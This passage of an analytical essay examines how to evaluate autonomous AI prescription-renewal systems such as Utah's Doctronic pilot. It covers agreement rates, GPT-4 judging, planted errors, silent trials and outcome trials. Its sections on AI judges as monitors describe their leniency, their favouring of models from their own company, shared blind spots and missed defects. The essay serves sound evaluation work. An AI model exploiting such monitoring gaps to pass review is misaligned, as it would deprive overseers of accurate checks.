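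Hadgu, and later Miller, criticised discrepant analysis as biased. The method applies a third test only to samples on which the first two disagree. Retesting can therefore turn a disagreement into a success for the new test, but it can't reveal mistakes that both tests made, even if the third test is perfect. The bias can grow if the third test resembles the new one, since both may give the same wrong result on a sample. Similarly, a second physician who reads the same AI summary as the first may repeat the first physician's mistake.

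The researchers who used discrepant analysis correctly saw that their original standard was flawed, but they mistakenly corrected it only where it disagreed with the new test. A service that wants to correct its physicians' mistaken objections should also send a random share of the accepted renewals to the second physician, without revealing which renewals the first physician accepted.

### Who judged the 99.2%

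Supporters of the Utah pilot have relied on a figure from another study, in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of cases. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covered 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from one week in March 2025. Each patient first described the problem to Doctronic's system, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note.

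A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, judged whether the two notes matched. It found the same leading diagnosis in 405 cases (81%) and compatible treatment plans in 496 (99.2%). No clinician examined all 500 pairs.

The instructions to GPT-4 defined a match generously. "Leg swelling" counted as consistent with deep vein thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot, because swelling can be a sign of the clot. Two treatment plans were consistent if one contained the main elements of the other plus extra ones, or if one was a single phrase and the other was long but similar in approach. These rules favour a system that writes long plans for several possible diagnoses, since a long plan is likely to include whatever the clinician chose. GPT-4 also rated how similar a physician's understanding of the patient would be after reading each note. The average rating of 6.1 out of 10 is hard to reconcile with near-perfect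 agreement in any strict sense.

The published examples show that two plans can match even when the system has missed important information. One woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. Doctronic's system gave a virus as the most likely cause and suggested a test for strep throat, with antibiotics if it was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, which was missing from the system's note, and decided to treat the woman for it. GPT-4 rated the plans compatible. Either plan might be defensible, but the agreement does not show that the system's interview missed the exposure.

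GPT-4 could also be too strict. It rejected the match for a man with long-standing acid reflux and trouble swallowing, although both notes called for an endoscopy and an acid-reducing drug. Its mistakes therefore didn't all favour the company, and without a human check of the matches, nobody can say whether they did so overall.

The system's influence on the clinicians is a more serious problem than the scoring. The clinicians received the system's note before they met the patient. In all four published examples, the clinician's account of the illness refers the reader to the "intake", apparently meaning that note. In the sore throat case, the clinician began the plan by writing that they had reviewed the plan of care from the intake with the patient. When a clinician adopts the system's plan by reference, comparing the two plans partly means comparing the system with itself.

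A physician examined only the mismatched diagnoses, which the paper counts as 97, although the 405 matches should leave 95. The physician could tell which notes came from the AI and judged its reasoning better in 35 cases and the clinician's better in nine. In another 36 the diagnoses were the same, and the remaining 17 were impossible to decide. Counting the 36 as matches would raise diagnostic agreement to about 88%, but this is again one-sided adjudication, since nobody reported a similar search for false matches among the 405.

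Hayat and colleagues, all of whom own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that they did not follow patients to learn the outcome, that seeing the AI's note may have biased the clinicians, and that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy". The company nevertheless markets the agreement rates as accuracy. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) describes the 81% match as "primary diagnosis accuracy". On another page of its website, the company puts the 99.2% under the heading "Accurate Answers" and adds, "We don't just aim for accuracy, we measure it."

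The study provides reasonable evidence that clinicians who had read the system's plans seldom made plans that contradicted them, but little evidence about how often the system's plans were right.

### Weighting disagreements by harm

Even a perfect count of errors would be a poor measure of safety, because some errors are much more harmful than others. The next table compares two invented systems that each renew 10,000 prescriptions, and weights each type of error by how bad it is.

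| Type of error | Weight | System with 97% agreement | System with 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed for 90 days instead of 30, with little risk | 1 | 290 | 80 |
| Renewed despite an overdue blood test | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Renewed a blood thinner despite signs of bleeding | 1,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Total errors | | 300 | 100 |
| Total weighted harm | | 490 | 5,380 |

If reviewers notice every error and never object by mistake, the system with 99% agreement makes a third as many errors but does about 11 times as much harm, nearly all of it from five renewals.

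People will disagree about the weights, but this comparison doesn't require exact ones. The system with 99% agreement is worse unless renewing a blood thinner for a bleeding patient is only about as bad as overlooking an overdue blood test. When the ranking does depend on the weights, whoever runs the review should choose them before seeing the results.

An agreement rate can't be weighted after the fact unless reviewers record why they objected and how much harm could have followed. Hayat and colleagues reported that none of the four mismatched plans carried an immediate or serious risk of harm. But that finding, like Doctronic's severity ratings in Utah, covers only cases in which somebody disagreed. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong durations but only 20% of dangerous renewals, their objections will make the system's errors look less serious than they are.

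The detection rate also needs to be weighted by harm. In the system with 99% agreement, reviewers who noticed all 95 of the less serious errors and none of the five dangerous ones would have found 95% of the errors, but those errors would account for only 7% of the harm.

Mistaken objections also need to be weighted by the harm they could cause, or caution will look harmless. A physician who mistakenly stops a patient's epilepsy drug may do more damage than the system would have done by renewing it.

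### When the system is better than the reviewer

When the system and the reviewer disagree, either may be wrong. On some tasks, we can no longer assume that the reviewer is usually the better judge.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

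Suppose that physicians with those scores reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses of the very hard cases by first making their own. If the system and the physicians made their mistakes independently, and never hit on the same wrong diagnosis, 100 cases would divide roughly as follows:

- Both are right in 30 cases, so they agree.
- The system is right and the physician wrong in 53.
- The physician is right and the system wrong in six.
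- Both are wrong, in different ways, in 11.

The agreement rate would be 30%. Counting every disagreement as the system's error would put its error rate at 70%, when the true rate was 17%. When only one of the two was right, it was the system in about nine cases out of ten.

High agreement would not be a reliable sign of quality either. A program that copied the physicians' answers would always agree with them but be right in only 36% of cases. If a company adjusted MAI-DxO to match physicians more closely, its agreement rate would rise as its accuracy fell, and a regulator who saw only the agreement rate would think the program had improved.

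Hayat and colleagues cite another comparison that shows the same problem in real consultations. K Health's system and the physicians at an online urgent-care service made the same recommendations in 56.8% of 461 visits. Expert judges rated the system's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%. Comparing 56.8% with Doctronic's 99.2% doesn't show which system gives better advice, because the two rates come from different tasks and use different definitions of agreement.

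MAI-DxO's results are limited because the cases were simulated, the physicians worked alone without specialist colleagues, and nobody measured whether patients would have done better. AI also outperformed physicians in a study of real emergency room patients, but by a smaller margin. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. A critic quoted by Medical Brief said the study did not show that AI was safe for routine clinical use.

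None of these results shows that software is better than physicians at renewing prescriptions. A renewal doesn't require working out a diagnosis, and the most dangerous mistakes come from facts the system never receives, which greater diagnostic skill won't supply. Still, a renewal system could apply a revised guideline its reviewer hasn't read, or account for a drug interaction the reviewer has forgotten, and the review would count its correct decision as an error.

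This makes a middling agreement rate, such as Utah's 91%, especially hard to interpret. A system that is right 99% of the time would have an agreement rate of about 92% if reviewers wrongly objected to 8% of its sound decisions and caught half of its errors. So would a system that is right only 75% of the time, if reviewers wrongly objected to 1% of its sound decisions and caught 30% of its errors.

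Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) raises the possibility that physicians will eventually make such systems perform worse. Always accepting the physician's diagnosis on Microsoft's hard cases would cut accuracy from 83% to 36%. But ignoring the physicians would miss the six cases in 100 that only they got right. In real care, physicians may also know something the system doesn't, like the clinician who learned about the daughter's strep infection.

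Telling those cases apart requires finding out what was wrong with the patient. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The independent evaluations will remove the influence that weakened Doctronic's study. But a disagreement alone won't show which assessment was right, so researchers will need later test results or the course of the illness to decide.

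## Designs that make agreement more informative

### Blind re-decision

In blind re-decision, physicians decide before they see the system's answer, which keeps automation bias out of the agreement rate. A service can also use this design to measure how strongly the answer sways its ordinary reviewers. Suppose it randomly splits 1,000 automatic renewals in half. Physicians who see the approval object to 20 of their 500 cases (4%), while physicians who decide blind refuse 45 of theirs (9%). Seeing the answer therefore seems to suppress about five objections per 100 cases, although with samples of this size the true figure could be anywhere from two to eight. Unless the service mixes in some escalated requests, the blind physicians will soon realise that the system approved every case they see.

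A refusal by a blinded physician doesn't prove that the system was wrong. If the system errs in 2% of cases and a physician independently errs in 4%, they will disagree in about 5.8% of cases, and the physician will be wrong in two-thirds of them. A panel with the full chart should settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the system. It should also examine a random sample of the agreements.

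In the first phase of the Utah pilot, Doctronic could hide the recommendation until the physician has entered a decision. This would add a few minutes per case and would not fill gaps in the record.

### Shadow running before launch

A company can make a similar comparison before its system affects anyone. In shadow running, also called a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive while clinicians treat patients as usual without seeing its answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that introduced its software this way. Radiologists could not see the software's results, so these could not bias them or delay care. The team reviewed the output afterwards.

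Shadow running can expose failures that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. In earlier tests it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it gave a higher score to an obstructed kidney than to an unobstructed one 90% of the time. In silent use on new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

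For prescription renewals, shadow running has one advantage over blind review of the system's own record. The patient's usual physician decides with the full chart, so a missing blood test can show up as a disagreement. But that physician may renew carelessly, and the panel still has to decide which decision was right.

A renewal chatbot is also harder to test silently than an image reader, because it has to interview the patient. Patients would need to answer questions that don't affect their prescription, and those who agree may be healthier or have more patience than the rest. And a silent trial can't show what happens after an automatic renewal, such as whether pharmacists catch the mistakes.

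*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers conduct and report them. A company that has completed a silent trial should therefore publish how many cases it included, who judged them, and whether it launched the version it tested.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a wrong decision that the organisers of a review place among the ordinary cases. If they plant 100 and the reviewers object to 60, the detection rate *s* is about 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 69%. The organisers can estimate the false objection rate *f* by adding decisions that a panel has confirmed as correct and counting how many the reviewers object to.

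With both rates, they can work backwards from the objection rate *o*, which is the share of ordinary decisions that reviewers reject. Since *o* is 1 − *A*, where *A* is the agreement rate, the agreement formula becomes *o* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for the error rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which its inventors published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

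*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The more dangerous of the two invented systems compared earlier had an agreement rate of 96.1%, so its objection rate was 3.9%. If *s* is 30% and *f* is 1% in the planted cases, the estimated error rate is (3.9 − 1) / (30 − 1) = 10%, which matches the true rate.

Researchers now use the same correction when a language model judges another model's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the uncertainty. With *n* ordinary reviews, *w* planted errors and *c* confirmed-correct decisions, the standard error of *e* is approximately:

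√[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *e*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*w* + (1 − *e*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*c* ] / (*s* − *f*)

For the dangerous system, that gives these ranges:

| Ordinary reviews | Planted errors | Confirmed-correct decisions | Plausible range for *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 4–16% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 5–15% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 7–13% |

Adding 900 test cases improves the estimate considerably, whereas adding 9,000 ordinary reviews barely improves it. Much of the uncertainty comes from *f*, the false objection rate. If its true value were 2% instead of 1%, the same objection rate would imply an error rate of 6.8%. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot of each type of test case, then collecting more of whichever type would narrow the range most.

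The correction becomes unstable when reviewers are bad at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, because dividing by a small *s* − *f* magnifies any mistake in the other figures. With *s* at 30% and *f* at 1%, a one-point mistake in the objection rate shifts the estimate by 3.4 percentage points. If reviewers caught 10% of errors and rejected 5% of correct decisions, the same mistake would shift the estimate by 20 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method also assumes *s* is larger than *f*.

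If a reviewer never objects, no formula can recover the errors they missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the model flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the defect rate for that batch was zero or less.

A detection rate measured on one system may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one language model judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The gap between *s* and *f* was 38 points for one model's answers and 9 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better one appear worse, with high apparent confidence. A renewal service should therefore plant new errors after any update that changes the kinds of mistakes its system makes.

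### Realistic plants and reviewers who spot them

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong doses but only 20% of subtler mistakes. If half of the planted errors are wrong doses, *s*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, appears to be 55%. If only a tenth of the system's natural errors are wrong doses, the true *s* is 27%. With a true error rate of 10% and a false objection rate of 1%, the organisers would then estimate an error rate of about 4.8%, less than half the true rate.

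The best errors to plant are real mistakes that someone found in another way, such as through a full-chart review or a pharmacist's call. The organisers can also alter one fact in a genuine case, provided they change everything that depends on it. Some errors can't be usefully planted because reviewers couldn't detect them from the record. If the record lacks a kidney test, as in the lisinopril case, a wrong renewal looks the same as a correct one. Planted errors can therefore be used to correct for inattentive reviewers, but not to estimate how many errors are invisible in the record.

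Airports have long used planted errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether they caught it. Many countries require this (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports under European rules, screeners whose detection rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

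Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the projected threats. But 51 of them rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. These problems were more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall, so recognising fakes would have inflated the detection rate by six points. That is tolerable, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose. A greater danger is that screeners learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Reviewers of renewals could do the same if planted cases had unusual dates or came from patients with no earlier records.

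Planting errors also changes how well reviewers catch errors, which is what it is meant to measure. Airports plant fake threats partly because seeing threats more often and getting feedback should help screeners find more of them. The detection rate therefore applies to reviewers who expect planted errors, and it may fall if a company stops planting them once it has its permit. Planted errors should also be fairly rare. A service that adds five to 500 ordinary reviews each month needs 20 months to reach 100, but adding 50 a month may make reviewers unusually alert.

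The ethical problems are manageable when review happens after the fact, because a planted case needn't involve a real patient. The service has to keep the case out of medical records and intercept any objection before someone calls a pharmacy. In pre-issuance review, it must also ensure that a planted prescription can never be dispensed. Reviewers should know in advance that the service plants errors and how it will use the results. If they could lose their jobs over a low score, they have a reason to object to anything doubtful, which raises *f*.

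### Two independent reviewers

Two reviewers can provide an estimate of how many errors they both missed, without any planted cases. They separately check the same random sample, which must include renewals that an earlier reviewer accepted. Suppose the first finds 12 errors in 1,000 renewals, the second finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second reviewer caught six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second catches about half of all errors. The second reviewer's 10 errors would then be half of the total, so the estimated total is 20:

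12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain. This is capture-recapture estimation, which biologists use to count animals. For example, they mark the fish they catch in a lake, return them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

This method uses real errors rather than planted ones, but its estimate is imprecise when there are few of them. One more error found by both reviews would have made the estimated total 17, and one fewer would have made it 24. The second review also doubles the work. At five minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 renewals twice takes about 167 hours.

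The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to catch an error the first caught than one the first missed, which is seldom true. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy to catch and 20 hard. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each easy error and a 10% chance of catching each hard one. On average, each finds 18, with 13 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 25. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find mostly the easy errors, and this overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. If the hard errors are invisible in the record, neither reviewer finds any of them, and the formula estimates only the 20 easy ones.

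The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on drug interactions, they will find few of the same errors even if each is thorough. Mistaken objections also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers rarely make the same one. If each reviewer in the first example added five mistaken objections, the formula would give 17 × 15 / 6, or about 43. A panel therefore has to confirm the objections before anyone calculates the estimate.

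Reviewers are less likely to miss the same errors if they work from different information. A physician could read the system's record while a pharmacist interviews the patient or reads the full chart. Evaluators can also check the results against errors they planted. In the first example, the reviewers seem to catch 60% and 50% of real errors. If they catch 90% of planted errors, the planted ones are probably too easy to spot.

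### Language models as reviewers

The language model that checks conversations in the Utah pilot can read every case, which physicians won't do in the last phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic does not specify which model to use or what share of errors it must catch.

Language models judge narrow questions well. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as listing the diagnoses in a text and noting whether another model had echoed a clinician. When a clinician checked the results, at least 95% of the items GPT-5.1 had identified were correct, and it had identified at least 96% of the items it should have.

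Broader judgements are less reliable. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a test in which five open models judged eight aspects of the safety of medical answers and agreed with people 68% to 99% of the time. But a judge that never reports an omission will also agree with people most of the time if omissions are rare. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which more than 400 physicians rated real cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In another study it cites, the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends testing a judge against physicians separately on each criterion, since a judge good at checking facts may be bad at judging treatment.

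AI judges can be stricter or more lenient than clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of language models scored AI health agents almost a full level lower on clinical safety than clinicians did. The researchers call this a desirable direction for an evaluation standard, but strictness creates extra work when physicians must follow up every alert. If 2% of 10,000 renewals are wrong, and a judge flags 60% of those and 10% of the correct ones, only 120 of its 1,100 alerts will be justified. Physicians may then start to dismiss the alerts.

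*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found lenient scoring on a question closer to the main danger in renewals. Afrasyab cut off the second half of the patient's last message in 50 medical conversations and asked four AI models to reply. A good reply would recognise that something was missing or avoid a confident answer. Four AI judges, from the same four companies as the models, then scored the replies, and clinicians scored 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each one.

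The judges approved between 66% and 84% of those replies, while the two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so the judges were not clearly more lenient than clinicians in general. The gap was larger for the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing. The judges approved 79% of these on average, and the clinicians approved 46% and 68%. The test was somewhat artificial because most of the messages broke off in the middle of a word, an obvious sign of missing information that would not be there if a patient forgot to mention a drug.

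The same study offers some evidence that a judge favours models from its own company. After accounting for each judge's general leniency, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5's replies gained about ten percentage points from the judge from the same company, enough to change which model seemed safest. The evidence is suggestive at best because the study had only four judges and four models.

Shared errors matter more for safety than favouritism does. Suppose physicians catch half of a system's mistakes and an AI judge also catches half. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If the judge catches only the mistakes that physicians also catch, it adds nothing. A judge built on the same model as the renewal system may rely on the same outdated fact about a drug, and any judge that reads only the transcript lacks the same blood test result that the system lacked. *A Scoping Review of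 LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that self-preference may reinforce errors common to a model family. A judge from a different company, with access to the patient's chart, would reduce both problems.

An AI judge can be useful without being accurate enough to certify the system. Physicians could review everything it flags, plus a random sample of what it passes. The sample is essential because a judge's alerts can miss most problems. The judge in *Catching One in Five* found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. AI judges are also much cheaper to test with planted errors than physicians, since running thousands of cases costs little and fatigue doesn't affect the results. The MedJUDGE framework includes such a test, using known errors of varying severity.

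### An independent reference standard

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) compared the results of the retinal system LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, with those of an independent reading centre, so the trial did not depend on whether clinicians accepted the system's answers. The centre's graders had wider photographs than the system, as well as scans of the retina's layers that it never received, so they could find disease that its images did not show.

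IDx-DR agreed with the reading centre on 87.2% of people with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, exceeding the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The separate figures matter because, in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, IDx-DR and a program that called everyone healthy would both match the reading centre about 90% of the time.

Later trials measured what happened when clinics used the system. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during a clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. A separate cluster-randomised trial found that the system increased a specialist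 clinic's productivity. Both trials measured benefits that no review of the system's decisions could have measured, though neither showed that it saved anyone's sight.

Such evidence is uncommon even in eye screening. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomised trial as the strongest evidence for LumineticsCore, but for several competing products it found only silent trials or studies of stored images.

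For renewals, a panel of physicians would need the full chart, a new patient interview, and any blood tests the drug requires. That would be too expensive for every case, but the panel could judge a few hundred this way.

### Patient outcomes and randomised rollout

*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge medical AI by whether it improves patients' health, as they would a treatment. For renewals, researchers could link each decision to later hospital admissions, laboratory results, pharmacy records and deaths. Linked records would include harms that Doctronic never hears about.

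A count of harms is hard to interpret without a comparison, because some people who take blood thinners will bleed however carefully someone renews their prescriptions. For the fairest comparison, a service could randomly assign eligible requests to automatic renewal or to a physician, or introduce automatic renewal at clinics in a random order. This would also address the complaint that critics hold software to a higher standard than doctors, since both would face the same test. The comparison would also include harm from delays and wrong refusals.

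Detecting rare harms requires very large trials. Suppose one physician renewal in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk under automatic renewal, researchers need about 23,500 renewals in each group. If the starting risk is one in 10,000, they need about 235,000 in each group. At the Utah pilot's pace of under 600 renewals in nine months, filling the automatic group in the smaller trial would take nearly 30 years.

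A trial becomes practical if it measures outcomes that are more common than injury. If 10% of patients whose physicians renew their prescriptions have an overdue blood test three months later, a trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group to detect a rise to 12%. A trial could also measure high potassium, uncontrolled blood pressure and days without medicine. These measures are useful only to the extent that they predict injury, and a system could do well on all of them while renewing blood thinners for the few patients who are bleeding.

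*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) shows how hard it is to show that fewer errors lead to better health. The study compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. At follow-up, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, but the difference could have been due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would require following up about 24,000 patients in each group.

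The Kenyan assistant advised clinicians, so the study is not evidence that automated decisions are safe. It does show that a service can measure errors and outcomes in the same patients, and that even a large study may reach a firm conclusion only about errors.

Outcome studies can also miss what happens to patients who move away or use a hospital whose records the researchers can't link, and the company may update its software before the results arrive. A difference between the groups doesn't identify which renewals were wrong, so physicians still have to review individual cases to find the cause.

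Utah has left most of this work until later. In March 2026, Stanford Law School reported that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after launch, though the state has since begun one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose to collect core safety data first and measure most outcomes in later phases, once it had further established safety. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list structured, monitored trials as one possible long-term model for regulating medical AI. Under the current schedule, however, the decision to let renewals go out without a physician's approval comes before most of the evidence on patient outcomes.
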